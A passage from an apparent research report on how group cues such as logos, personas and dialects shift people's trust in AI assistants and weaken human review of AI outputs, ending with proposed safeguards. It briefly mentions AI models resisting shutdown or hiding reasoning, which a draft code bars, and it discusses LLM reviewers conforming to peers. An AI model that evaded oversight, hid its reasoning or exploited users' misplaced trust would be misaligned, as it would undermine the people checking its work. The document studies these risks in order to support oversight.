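A cue can also be genuine but uninformative. Trademark law stops a stranger from putting a university's logo on a chatbot, but the university can put it on a rented model that it has never tested. The logo then correctly identifies the provider, but it is no reason to trust the answers more, because the provider has done nothing to make them more reliable.

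Even a valid cue adds little when most systems are reliable. If 90% of assistants are reliable, a cue that is three times as common among reliable assistants as among unreliable ones raises the chance that an assistant is reliable from 90% to about 96%. A cue's validity also depends on what the user wants to know, such as where their data goes or whether an answer is right.

### How checked answers change an estimate

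A user with a record of the system's answers needs the cue less. The stronger the first impression, the more results it takes to outweigh it. One common statistical method treats a first impression as if it were a set of past results and adds real results as they come in.

Suppose that without a cue, a user trusts a new assistant as if they had already seen it give 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, an estimate of 80%. An in-group cue adds 10 imagined right answers, which raises the estimate to 90% (18 out of 20). The assistant is actually right 70% of the time. After 20 checked answers, 14 of them right, the estimate is about 73% (22 out of 30) without the cue and 80% (32 out of 40) with it.

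| Answers checked | Estimate without the cue | Estimate with the cue | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 20 | 73% | 80% | 7 |
| 100 | 71% | 73% | 2 |

Both users' estimates approach the true figure, but the user who saw the cue takes much longer to get there. After n checked answers, the user without the cue is too optimistic by 1/(10 + n) and the user with it by 4/(20 + n). The user without the cue needs 40 checked answers to come within two percentage points of the true figure, while the user with it needs 180. If neither ever finds out which answers were right, their estimates stay at 80% and 90%.

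The table assumes that both users check the same number of answers, but someone who expects a system to be right has less reason to check it. Suppose each user checks answers only while their estimate is below 85%. The user without the cue starts at 80%, checks every answer and reaches 71% after 100 answers. The user with the cue starts at 90%, checks nothing and stays at 90%. The gap between their estimates grows from 10 points to 19, even though both had access to the same information.

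The idea that experience corrects the first impression also assumes that users count an in-group system's errors the same way they count any other system's. If a system is right 70% of the time, a user who dismisses half its errors as bad luck counts 15 failures instead of 30 for every 70 successes, and their estimate of its accuracy eventually settles at about 82%. A user so disappointed that they count each error twice settles at about 54%. More experience doesn't correct either estimate, because the user keeps miscounting the errors.

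### Learning with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how people learn from an AI adviser's record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first four conversations established the adviser's record. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

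The table shows how many switched in that last conversation in the first three experiments, which used GPT-4.5.

| Experiment | Participant's view of the last question | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
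| 3 (97 students) | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The adviser's record made a large difference when people received feedback. Without feedback, the researchers detected no effect, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The third experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so testing different students at different times does not explain the contrast.

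None of the four experiments varied a group cue, so applying their results to group labels is an inference, though a reasonable one when there is no feedback.

With feedback, people seem to learn faster than the users in the invented example. In that example, four wrong answers in a row would lower the estimate only from 80% to 57%, or from 90% to 75% for the user who saw the cue. In the third experiment, participants whose adviser had been wrong four times followed it less than a third as often as those whose adviser had been right. The figures are not directly comparable, because the example concerns expectations and the experiment measured choices. But they suggest that a first impression of an AI may count for fewer than ten imagined results, and if so, a few clear failures would correct it.

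Correction was still incomplete. In the first experiment, 61% of participants who had just seen the adviser fail four times let it change their minds again, even though they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. A good record could also mislead people. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always false, and 67% of the people who had learned to trust it gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of on average. A label that people treat like a good record might make them equally willing to give up correct answers.

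People without feedback could still partly tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, these participants accepted the always-right adviser's answers 83% of the time and the always-wrong adviser's answers 53% of the time. They also reported afterwards that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes. Yet in the last conversation they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Catching an in-group system in an occasional error may therefore not change a user's opinion of it.

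The third experiment also replaced the conversation with a single line stating the supposedly correct answer. Far fewer people followed these hints, but when participants got feedback, a good record still made them more likely to do so (25% against 6%). On the main measure, the benefit of a good record was not significantly smaller than in conversation. This fits the idea that participants were learning how well the adviser's recommendation predicted the right answer, and didn't need to bond with the adviser. There was borderline evidence from a second measure, how far people's confidence moved, that conversation added something.

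Jones and colleagues recruited 263 people online, who took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant and always received feedback. The first time the adviser disagreed with them, 83% of those with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those with a human. By the last conversation, 90% followed an AI that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%. The researchers conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it.

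If people already follow an unlabelled AI most of the time, an in-group cue can raise their reliance only slightly, while an out-group cue can lower it a lot. This could be one reason out-group penalties are easier to find than in-group gains. The explanation would apply mainly to subjects like physics, where people readily defer to a machine.

Users can also learn from feedback that an answer is wrong without learning why, and they could use a group label to infer the reason. In the first experiment, participants whose adviser was always wrong thought honest errors (5.7 out of 7) about as likely as someone having instructed it to mislead them (5.9). A user could easily attribute an in-group system's errors to accident and a rival's to deceit, and would then correct one first impression much more slowly than the other. These experiments can't show whether people do this, because no participant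 had a group to reason from.

The conditions also differ from everyday use, since participants earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations in one sitting. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how well the results apply to politics, ethics and other subjects tied to people's identities, where group cues are likely to matter most. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, AI advice brought people's choices together more strongly among frequent AI users, which is an encouraging sign about longer use. These users may have learned to discount flattery, but they probably differ from other people in other ways too.

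### Learning about partners from one's own country and abroad

Experiments on trust between people have varied both a partner's group and the partner's record of behaviour. Vermue, Seger and Sanfey's *Group-based Biases Influence Learning about Individual Trustworthiness* used the trust game, in which sending money to a partner pays only if the partner returns enough of it. Participants played 15 rounds with each of eight partners, four from their own country and four from elsewhere in Western Europe. A figure in the colours of a flag showed each partner's nationality. The partners were actually computer programs, half of which returned 45% to 70% of what they received, while the other half returned 0% to 35%.

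Each cell below gives the average number of tokens, out of ten, that participants sent to partners from their own country, followed by the average sent to foreign partners. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Participants | First round | Last round, generous partners | Last round, selfish partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 Dutch students | 4.61 / 5.39* | 7.72 / 8.81* | 2.94 / 2.06 |
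| 59 British students | 4.63 / 5.17* | 7.32 / 7.78 | 3.44 / 3.59 |
| 107 British students | 4.90 / 4.99 | 6.21 / 6.82 | 1.92 / 2.10 |

A partner's behaviour mattered far more than nationality. Averaged over all rounds, the difference between generous and selfish partners ranged from d = 1.13 to d = 2.22 across the three studies, while the difference between foreign partners and compatriots ranged from d = 0.09 to d = 0.27.

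The small bias that appeared favoured foreigners. Vermue and colleagues suggest that students tend to hold egalitarian views and think well of other Western Europeans. In the first British study, people who identified strongly with their nationality favoured their compatriots, but this pattern did not appear in the other two studies. A designer who assumes that users will prefer their own country's assistant could be wrong about many of them.

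Vermue and colleagues conclude that group bias lasts when a partner behaves well and disappears when the partner behaves badly. If they are right, a difference in trust between an in-group and an out-group AI system could persist for a long time, because an assistant that is right 95% of the time gives its users mostly good experiences, and users would miss its rare errors.

The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak, though. By the last round, only the Dutch study found a significant difference between generous partners. In the larger British study, where all the foreign partners were Austrian, participants had no bias at the start and developed one during the game, so their bias was not a first impression that survived experience.

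AI companies also replace their models every few months, so users often have to decide whether to trust a new system from a familiar source. Another pair of experiments, reported in *Member-to-member generalisation in trust behaviour*, is closer to that situation. Vermue and colleagues gave 135 British students a different partner in each of ten rounds. Some students met only supporters of their own party, some met only supporters of the UK Independence Party (UKIP), and some did not know their partners' politics.

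In the first round, participants sent an average of 5.89 tokens to supporters of their own party, 4.45 to partners whose politics they did not know, and 2.56 to UKIP supporters. The in-group gain was therefore 1.44 tokens and the out-group penalty 1.89. The researchers chose UKIP because students particularly disliked it, and they excluded anyone without a clear preference for another party, so these gaps are probably larger than most political labels would produce.

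The first three partners all returned money generously, and students responded by sending more to the next stranger. The increase was about 0.86 tokens a round for UKIP supporters, compared with 0.22 for the students' own side. The next two partners returned nothing. Students then cut what they sent at similar rates in every group, and more sharply than they had raised it after good experiences. Afterwards they still tended to send more to their own party than to UKIP supporters, though a few rounds had narrowed the gap.

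If people treat AI in the same way, good experiences with one model from a distrusted country should make them more willing to try another, and a trusted maker could lose its advantage after a bad experience. But people have to use a system to learn from it. A player who sends nothing gets nothing back from either a generous or a selfish partner, so they can't tell which one they have. Similarly, people can't learn how reliable a chatbot is if they refuse to open it because a rival made it, or if they use their own side's without checking it.

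### When an in-group robot performs badly

Group loyalty might also make people judge their own side's system more harshly than an outsider's when it fails, which would be a black sheep effect. The usual explanation, from social identity theory, is that a bad member makes the group look bad, so the others disown that member to protect the group's reputation. Studies of human groups have found the effect when members defect to a rival team and when they break rules of fairness.

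Steain and colleagues looked for an in-group effect in two experiments with a pair of Nao robots. Psychology students at Western Sydney University tried to follow an object hidden under one of three moving cups. The researchers told them that "Psyc Bot" ran on an algorithm from psychologists at their own university and that "Eng Bot" ran on one from engineers in Cape Town. An experimenter actually controlled both robots. The robots suggested answers, and students could keep their own answer or change it.

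The first experiment, with 18 students, tested whether the stories created any loyalty when the robots performed equally well. Students sat closer to Psyc Bot (136 cm against 150 cm) and chose it to restart the game 33 times out of 45, but they were no more likely to accept its answers. They changed their own answers more often when both robots gave the same conflicting answer (54% of the time) than in response to an individual robot (22%).

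In the second experiment, 72 students played with one robot that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 70% of the time. Steain and colleagues report that students rated an in-group robot that performed badly as less intelligent, trustworthy and warm than an out-group robot that performed badly. They also sat further from Psyc Bot, the in-group robot, when it performed badly (151 cm, compared with 134 cm from Eng Bot). The researchers conclude that, on these measures, students treated the in-group robot as a black sheep.

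The seating result doesn't really support a black sheep effect. The experiment always paired a poor robot with a good one, so students who sat nearer to Eng Bot when Psyc Bot performed badly may just have preferred the better robot. Testing for the effect requires comparing two equally poor robots, and no student met both. The ratings are better evidence, but each student still judged the poor robot beside a better one from the other group.

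Nobody told the students which answers were right, either. They would have noticed mainly that the poorly performing robot disagreed with them more, so they may have been penalizing disagreement rather than incompetence. Similarly, users lost trust in a political chatbot from their own party when it disagreed with them. This reaction is less relevant when a system gives a wrong answer to a question the user has no opinion about, such as a calculation. Disagreement can seem disloyal, but a calculation error probably doesn't threaten how users see their group.

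The trust game does not support the idea. By the last round, participants had lost trust in selfish compatriots and selfish foreigners to about the same extent. Shared nationality may be too weak a bond for betrayal to matter. Church members might react more strongly if their church's chatbot misquoted scripture, because people seem to judge members of their own group most by the standards the group cares about.

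The students' use of the robots' advice showed the opposite pattern from their ratings. They accepted a poor Eng Bot's answers less often than a good one's, but their acceptance did not differ significantly between a poor and a good Psyc Bot. If the result holds up, people may complain about a failing assistant from their own group but keep taking its advice. An employer who relied on staff surveys would then see trust in the company chatbot fall and wrongly conclude that staff had become more careful with it.

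## From misplaced trust to missed errors in human oversight

Many organisations have a person check an AI system's work before it takes effect. The reviewer might approve an AI agent's request to send a payment or delete files, read code before it goes into a product, or confirm a recommendation about a patient or a loan. Few reviewers have time to examine everything closely, so they study some outputs and approve others with little scrutiny. Reviewers who trust an output to be right have less reason to look closely. A group cue could therefore lead them to miss an error they would have spotted at once by looking.

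### When a check is worth making

Suppose a missed error costs a team 50 minutes of later work and a check takes 4 minutes (all the figures in this example are invented). If a check catches every error, it saves 50p minutes on average, where p is the probability that the output is wrong. Checking pays when

50p > 4

which means when p is above 8%.

The assistant is wrong 10% of the time. A reviewer who believes this checks all 1,000 outputs, which takes 4,000 minutes. Another reviewer sees the team's name on the assistant, believes it is wrong only 6% of the time, and checks nothing. This reviewer misses 100 errors, which lose the team 5,000 minutes. The second reviewer's decision was sensible given that false belief, but the team lost 1,000 minutes more than it would have spent checking everything.

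The same false belief does no harm if a check takes 2 minutes, because checking is then worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 4%, and both reviewers check everything. It also does no harm if a check takes 6 minutes, because neither reviewer checks.

| Minutes per check | Checking pays above | Cost if reviewer believes 10% | Cost if reviewer believes 6% | Loss from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
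| 2 | 4% | 2,000 (checks) | 2,000 (checks) | 0 |
| 3.2 | 6.4% | 3,200 (checks) | 5,000 (doesn't check) | 1,800 |
| 4 | 8% | 4,000 (checks) | 5,000 (doesn't check) | 1,000 |
| 6 | 12% | 5,000 (doesn't check) | 5,000 (doesn't check) | 0 |

The cue matters only if it moves the reviewer's estimate of the error rate across the break-even rate. If a missed error wastes 5,000 minutes instead of 50, a 4-minute check saves time on average whenever the error rate is above 0.08%, and hardly any label would lead a careful reviewer to skip it. Group cues should therefore do the most damage in routine work, where it is unclear whether a check is worth the time.

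In a large team, people's estimates of the error rate will differ, so a cue changes how many of them check. If the estimates follow a bell curve around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 75% of the team will check when a check takes 4 minutes. If a cue lowers every estimate by 4 points, only about 25% will, which adds an average of about 500 minutes per 1,000 outputs. Lowering every estimate by 1 point would add about 120 minutes. Even a weak cue can therefore cause some missed errors in a large enough team.

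Real reviewers seem to check less carefully when they expect a system to be right, though they don't do this arithmetic. In an online fact-checking experiment, people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*). They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own information. Putting in less effort is reasonable if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but a team name doesn't indicate how accurate the system is.

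Real checks also miss errors. If a check catches only half of them, a 4-minute check is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 16%, so the reviewer who believes the rate is 10% should skip it too. Professional training does not guarantee a good check. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The physicians had enough information to override the classification but did not use it. In a second experiment, the treatment worked for nobody, and the physicians did not notice.

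### Too much suspicion

An out-group cue can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a different assistant is wrong only 5% of the time. Without checks, its errors waste 2,500 minutes per 1,000 outputs, while checking every output for 4 minutes takes 4,000. A reviewer who sees a rival company's name and expects a 10% error rate checks everything and loses 1,500 minutes. A manager could easily overlook this loss because the reviewer looks diligent and catches all 50 errors.

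Suspicion can also make reviewers reject right outputs. Suppose 80% of this assistant's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones contain something odd. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer will find something odd in 40 wrong outputs and 95 right ones, so an odd output has about a 30% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who thinks the assistant is wrong 15% of the time will estimate that chance at about 59%. If they reject every output that seems more likely wrong than right, they will reject 95 right outputs along with the 40 wrong ones.

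People make this kind of mistake with each other. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which people discounted the judgements of out-group members even on tasks where the out-group was more accurate. A company that worries only about over-reliance may not notice when reviewers ignore good advice, since nobody reports it.

### Whether people who trust more check less

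The best evidence on whether people check a chatbot's answers comes from the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which half of the answers were wrong and participants could look things up elsewhere. Most of the 199 participants did the same thing on every question, with 82 always visiting ordinary websites and 63 never doing so. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether participants looked elsewhere.

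People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other sources. Participants were also more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Both results fit the inspection example, in which people check when they expect errors. However, participants rated the difficulty of each question after answering it and their trust in chatbots after the whole task. Lower trust may therefore have been a result of checking rather than its cause, since someone who looked up an answer and found the chatbot wrong might then have reported less trust.

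Looking things up didn't reliably improve accuracy. Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but a given person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The people who used these tools may already have been better at judging answers.

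Doubting the chatbot could also lead to errors. Participants who thought a question was too hard for it were less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. This protected them from some errors, but they were slightly less accurate overall.

A summary of an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) reports a similar link between attitudes and scrutiny. Participants labelled data with AI suggestions of varying quality. Those who were sceptical of AI detected more errors, while those who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions. The researchers randomly varied features of the task but could not randomly assign attitudes, so sceptics may also differ from enthusiasts in how carefully they work.

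### Warmth, personalisation and social cues

An experimenter can avoid this problem by varying something about the system that might raise trust and then measuring what people do. Several recent experiments have varied a chatbot's manner in this way.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm style had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, though the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a sizeable one. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer and nearly doubled the odds that they would agree with a right one, although the result for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. It therefore seems to have made participants more likely to agree in general. There is little sign that it changed what Raees and Papangelis describe as appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act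 on the difference.

*Personalized to Persuade* tested warmth together with contextualisation, or explaining something in terms of the user's background. Its 407 participants read about Harborview, an imaginary city facing floods, and decided whether to approve a budget experts had recommended to cover the risks of a new flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it drew analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

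With each version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed the decision, and neither changed trust. But only about 290 people had first approved the budget, so the experiment would probably have failed to detect a change of ten percentage points.

Warmth and contextualisation did affect confidence in the experts, though not in the expected direction. The plain assistant reduced it most. Adding either cue alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, while adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. One possible reason is that praise and personal references made the attempt to persuade more obvious.

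In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found a larger effect on decisions. They asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymous pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For some participants it matched its style to their personality, and for some it connected its arguments to their circumstances, such as age, job, income or household.

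When the AI used people's circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking. Matching their personality had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how trustworthy, intelligent or correct people thought the AI was. But participants whose circumstances it used said it had influenced them more, so noticing the influence didn't prevent it.

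Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company weaken this finding, because they moved towards the AI's view by almost the same amount with the personal details (27.6 points) as without them (27.4 points). The details may have changed some close decisions about how to order the companies without much changing how people valued them.

The two experiments may have produced different results because personal circumstances are relevant to investing. A person's age and income are good reasons to prefer a safer or riskier company, while an analogy with their hobby provides no information about a flood barrier. Neither task had a correct answer, so neither experiment can show whether personalisation made people miss more errors.

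Other social cues have been found to change trust, but not shown to change behaviour. Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking into Trusting?*, varied whether ChatGPT displayed "typing behavior" and whether it addressed the user personally. Among 617 people, the typing cue raised trust in the system's benevolence. People who saw ChatGPT as more similar to themselves also trusted it more, but similarity did not explain the effect of typing. The study measured trust but not reliance. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured reliance on panels of three AI advisers and found no significant difference in reliance between advisers with a human-like appearance and standard ones.

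These cues differ from group cues, which suggest that the user and the system belong together. Warmth is a manner of speaking, and personalisation shows that a system knows something about the user. A chatbot from a rival country can be warmer than one carrying the logo of the user's employer. Social identity theory gives no reason to expect warmth to produce favouritism, because a stranger's friendliness does not raise the standing of one's own group.

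The categories can overlap, however. An assistant that explains something "based on your background in nursing" shows that it knows the user is a nurse, while one that says "we nurses" also claims to be a nurse itself. Personalisation might strengthen a group cue, because people favour members of their own group more when those members know they have the group in common. But the experiments on warmth and personalisation can't be used to predict the size or even the direction of any group effect. For example, when a model used African American English with people who speak it, they accepted slightly fewer of its suggestions.

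### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied a group cue in a real oversight task with known errors. The closest is *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026). They showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, either too harsh or too lenient, which the teachers could revise. They told some teachers that a person had given the mark and others that an AI had.

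According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, teachers from Greece corrected lenient marks at similar rates whatever the source, but were substantially less likely to correct a mark that was too harsh if they thought it came from an AI. The AI label widened the "grading fairness gap", a measure of how far off the revised marks remained, by 22%.

Teachers let through more harsh errors when they believed the mark came from an AI than when they believed it came from a fellow teacher, a member of their professional in-group. This is the opposite of what we would expect if shared membership made reviewers less vigilant. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of group membership, because the label "AI" also suggests particular abilities. PsyPost reports that teachers took a harsh mark as a sign that the program was rigorous, and that their beliefs about its ability and responsibility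 explained over half of the effect.

The same teachers rated AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague, and most said they did not want to use it. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told PsyPost. This seems to contradict Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptics catch more errors, but that study compared sceptics with enthusiasts, while Goulas and colleagues compared the same kind of teacher under two labels. A teacher can dislike AI and still think that its harsh mark is probably rigorous.

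There is stronger evidence that group cues lead people to accept errors from other people. Soffer and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which participants heard others give an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with it 32% of the time when there was no group cue, 58% when the others belonged to their in-group, and 8% when the others belonged to an out-group. These differences are far larger than any in the research on AI. But people answering in public may repeat a wrong answer to avoid standing out among their peers, which isn't a concern for a reviewer alone with a chatbot.

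### From the laboratory to the workplace

Using the existing experiments to predict missed errors at work requires assuming, first, that the cue changes how many errors reviewers expect. Many cues mainly affect how much goodwill people attribute to a system, and someone checking a calculation has little reason to care whether the assistant means well. But someone approving an agent's actions has to consider whether it might do something nobody asked for, as well as whether it might make a mistake. An in-group cue could therefore make them less careful even if it raised only their trust in the agent's goodwill.

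Reviewers must also have some freedom to decide how carefully to check each output. A rule that a person must approve every output doesn't remove this freedom, because people can approve outputs without reading them. The rule may only hide how carefully they checked, since the records will show a completed review either way.

The cue's effect must also last. In most experiments, participants first see a label a few minutes before they react to it. An employee who sees the same logo every day may stop noticing it. But a false impression may also persist, because a reviewer who skips checks will seldom get the feedback that could correct it.

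Finally, the error must get past any checks that come after the reviewer. Automatic tests will catch some faults in code, and a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose that a doctor approved. Professionals also have more at stake. They can lose their jobs over a bad decision, while nobody in the Harborview experiment suffered for one. That should make professionals more careful, but they may also have hundreds of outputs to review and a deadline.

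A direct test would need many professional reviewers. If they normally missed 40% of an assistant's errors and an in-group name on the screen raised this to 50%, researchers would need about 385 reviewers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming one planted error per reviewer. Fewer would be enough if each reviewer saw several errors. Researchers should also record how often reviewers reject correct work.

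### When the reviewer is also a model

Companies can also use language models to review other models' work, but the reviewers may have group biases of their own. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the others shared their group and 7.6% when the others belonged to a different one. Even the meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" produced both the increase and the decrease. When the groups were model families, the in-group increase was not statistically significant, though 10 of the 12 models conformed more to their own family. Most of the differences disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering, so the risk is greatest with cheaper reviewers that answer immediately.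 Conforming to seven peers also differs from missing a fault in one agent's work. And because the peers were always wrong, the experiment can't show whether the models judged out-group answers better or would have rejected correct ones too. A reviewer model from a different developer might therefore catch more of an agent's errors and also reject more of its good work.

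## Safeguards for reviewers, developers and regulators

Safeguards can act at any step between a group cue and a missed error. Researchers have tested some against over-reliance in general, but apparently none against a group cue, so applying their results here takes some inference.

### Hiding the cue during review

The most direct safeguard is to hide the cue. Review software can replace the assistant's name, logo and avatar with a code such as "System 4", so that reviewers can still learn how often that system is right. The best evidence that this could help comes from the teachers who corrected fewer overly harsh marks when they thought an AI had given them. Hiding the source would have removed that difference.

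A logo is easy to hide, but an assistant's persona is harder to hide because it shows in the text, for example when the assistant writes "we nurses" or uses a regional dialect. Software could rewrite the text to remove these cues, but it could also add mistakes.

A model's name can also be useful evidence. A reviewer who knows that a foreign model handles local tax law badly should check its tax advice more carefully. But the organisation could replace the name with a code and show the system's record on tax questions beside it, which would be more informative than the name. Blinding suits organisations that send work from several models to the same reviewers. It doesn't work in a company with only one assistant, because everyone there knows who made it.

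### What developers let a system claim

Reviewers need less protection if a system doesn't appeal to group membership. Developers can give it a neutral voice by default, stop it from claiming memberships it doesn't have, and let it adopt a dialect or persona only when the user asks.

A neutral default is hard to define. Standard English has its own associations with class and race, and Americans may assume that an unlabelled chatbot is American. A company that chooses a neutral default may also lose customers, since people say they trust politically like-minded chatbots more. The case against false claims of membership is simpler, because a chatbot that says "we nurses" or "as a fellow Catholic" gives the user a false reason to trust it.

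Some developers' published rules already cover part of this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when a business has given it another name and personality. It also tells Claude not to manipulate users and, by default, to give balanced information on contested political questions and not to share its own opinions on them. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to take an objective point of view by default and not to steer users towards an agenda. A guideline on accents also asks voice models to adopt or drop an accent on request and to avoid stereotyped portrayals.

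Under rules like these, a model should not sincerely claim to be a nurse or volunteer a political party's opinions. But a business can still give the model the company's name, colours and tone of voice, which is how employees are most likely to encounter an in-group cue at work.

Microsoft put Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* out for public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. It bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). Neither rule would stop a model from using a team name, but the ban on hiding reasoning could help reviewers, because a mistake is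 easier to find when the steps that led to it are visible.

A serious objection to restrictions on dialect is that adapting to people's language widens access. A patient who reads standard English slowly may understand medical advice better in familiar words, and neutral wording doesn't make advice safer if nobody understands it. This is a strong reason for systems to understand every dialect and reply in the language the user writes in. It is a weaker reason to imitate the user's dialect unasked, because speakers of African American English in a study by Basoah and colleagues accepted slightly fewer suggestions from a model that used their dialect. Short sentences and common words help speakers of any dialect without suggesting that the system is one of them.

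Waiting for a request also has a drawback, because the people who would benefit most may not know that they can ask. A developer could make this less likely by offering the choice on the first screen instead of in a settings menu.

### Reliability figures and feedback

A published reliability figure can quickly outweigh a cue. In the earlier invented example, an in-group cue raised a user's estimate of an assistant's accuracy from 80% to 90%. Suppose the user then learns that the assistant got 350 of 500 test questions right, and gives these results the same weight as answers they had checked themselves. Their estimate falls to about 71%, compared with about 70% without the cue. The cue's effect shrinks from ten percentage points to about half a point.

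Real people make less use of such figures. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered difficult questions alone and got 37.0% right. They then saw an AI's answers, and the researchers told them the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 49.8%. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had in the past, copying all its answers would have raised their accuracy about three times as much. Adding explanations of the AI's answers left accuracy at 48.8%. These participants relied on the AI too little even when told its past accuracy, and an out-group cue could have reduced their reliance further.

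Stating a system's overall accuracy still looks more promising than showing a confidence score beside each answer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a system's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust substantially, while confidence scores hardly did. Overall figures can also raise reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 test of a device that helps soldiers tell friend from foe. People who knew how reliable the device was trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not.

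Some displays also change how well people judge for themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants estimated the probability that a cell was a "blast", an immature blood cell, before and after seeing an AI's output. The researchers scored the estimates by their calibration error,

(1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

where N is the total number of estimates, nₖ is the number that gave the probability pₖ, and oₖ is the share of those cells that really were blasts. A perfectly calibrated person scores 0.

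Among people who saw the AI's original probabilities, the error score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, so the typical gap between their estimates and the truth shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. People who saw only the AI's category, or probabilities that the researchers had recalibrated, did not improve. The original AI gave cautious estimates, and participants' answers became more cautious too. An organisation therefore can't assume that the most accurate display will make its reviewers most accurate, and should test displays on them.

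*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites research suggesting that people can make better decisions when an AI appears more confident than it should be. Inflated confidence might help people who trust a good system too little, but it would further raise the trust of a reviewer who already trusts an in-group system too much. Reviewers who discovered the inflation would also have reason to doubt every later confidence figure.

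The main burden of an honest accuracy figure is the testing it requires. Someone has to collect test questions with known answers for each kind of task, and repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model. A single average isn't enough, since a system that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 70% of the time about rare drug interactions. Examples can help convey such limits. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes an experiment with a system that classifies skin lesions. One group learns that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion may greatly change the system's prediction.

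Feedback lets reviewers learn from experience how reliable a system is. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an adviser's record clearly affected whether people followed its advice only when they learned the right answers. Complaints are a poor source of feedback because they reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. An organisation could have a second person check a random 5% of decisions, both approvals and rejections, and tell reviewers the results within a day or two. A reviewer who handles 200 outputs a week would get about ten results. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, only about one of those would involve an error, so it could take months to correct a first impression.

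### Why labels and warnings are uncertain tools

Disclosure is easy, but its effect on users is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues found that Americans credited a chatbot with less goodwill when it was labelled Chinese, but the label did not measurably change how much the chatbot persuaded them. A national label might therefore make users more suspicious of a chatbot without making them more careful about accepting its claims.

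A warning about bias can have a stronger effect and still do harm. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made people resist a chatbot that defended the consensus among economists, so more of them kept their mistaken beliefs. A reviewer who reads that a system leans towards the other party may reject its correct outputs along with its wrong ones.

Disclosing a system's origin also creates a group cue. If a law made every chatbot display its maker's nationality, users who had never thought about where chatbots come from would see this information each time they opened one, and some would trust their own country's products more as a result.

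A disclosure is more useful if it shows reviewers where to look for errors. A pharmacist who reads "In last month's tests, this system got 12% of drug interactions wrong" has a reason to check interactions without distrusting everything else. However, an organisation might display such a warning without giving reviewers time to act on it.

### Recording a judgement first

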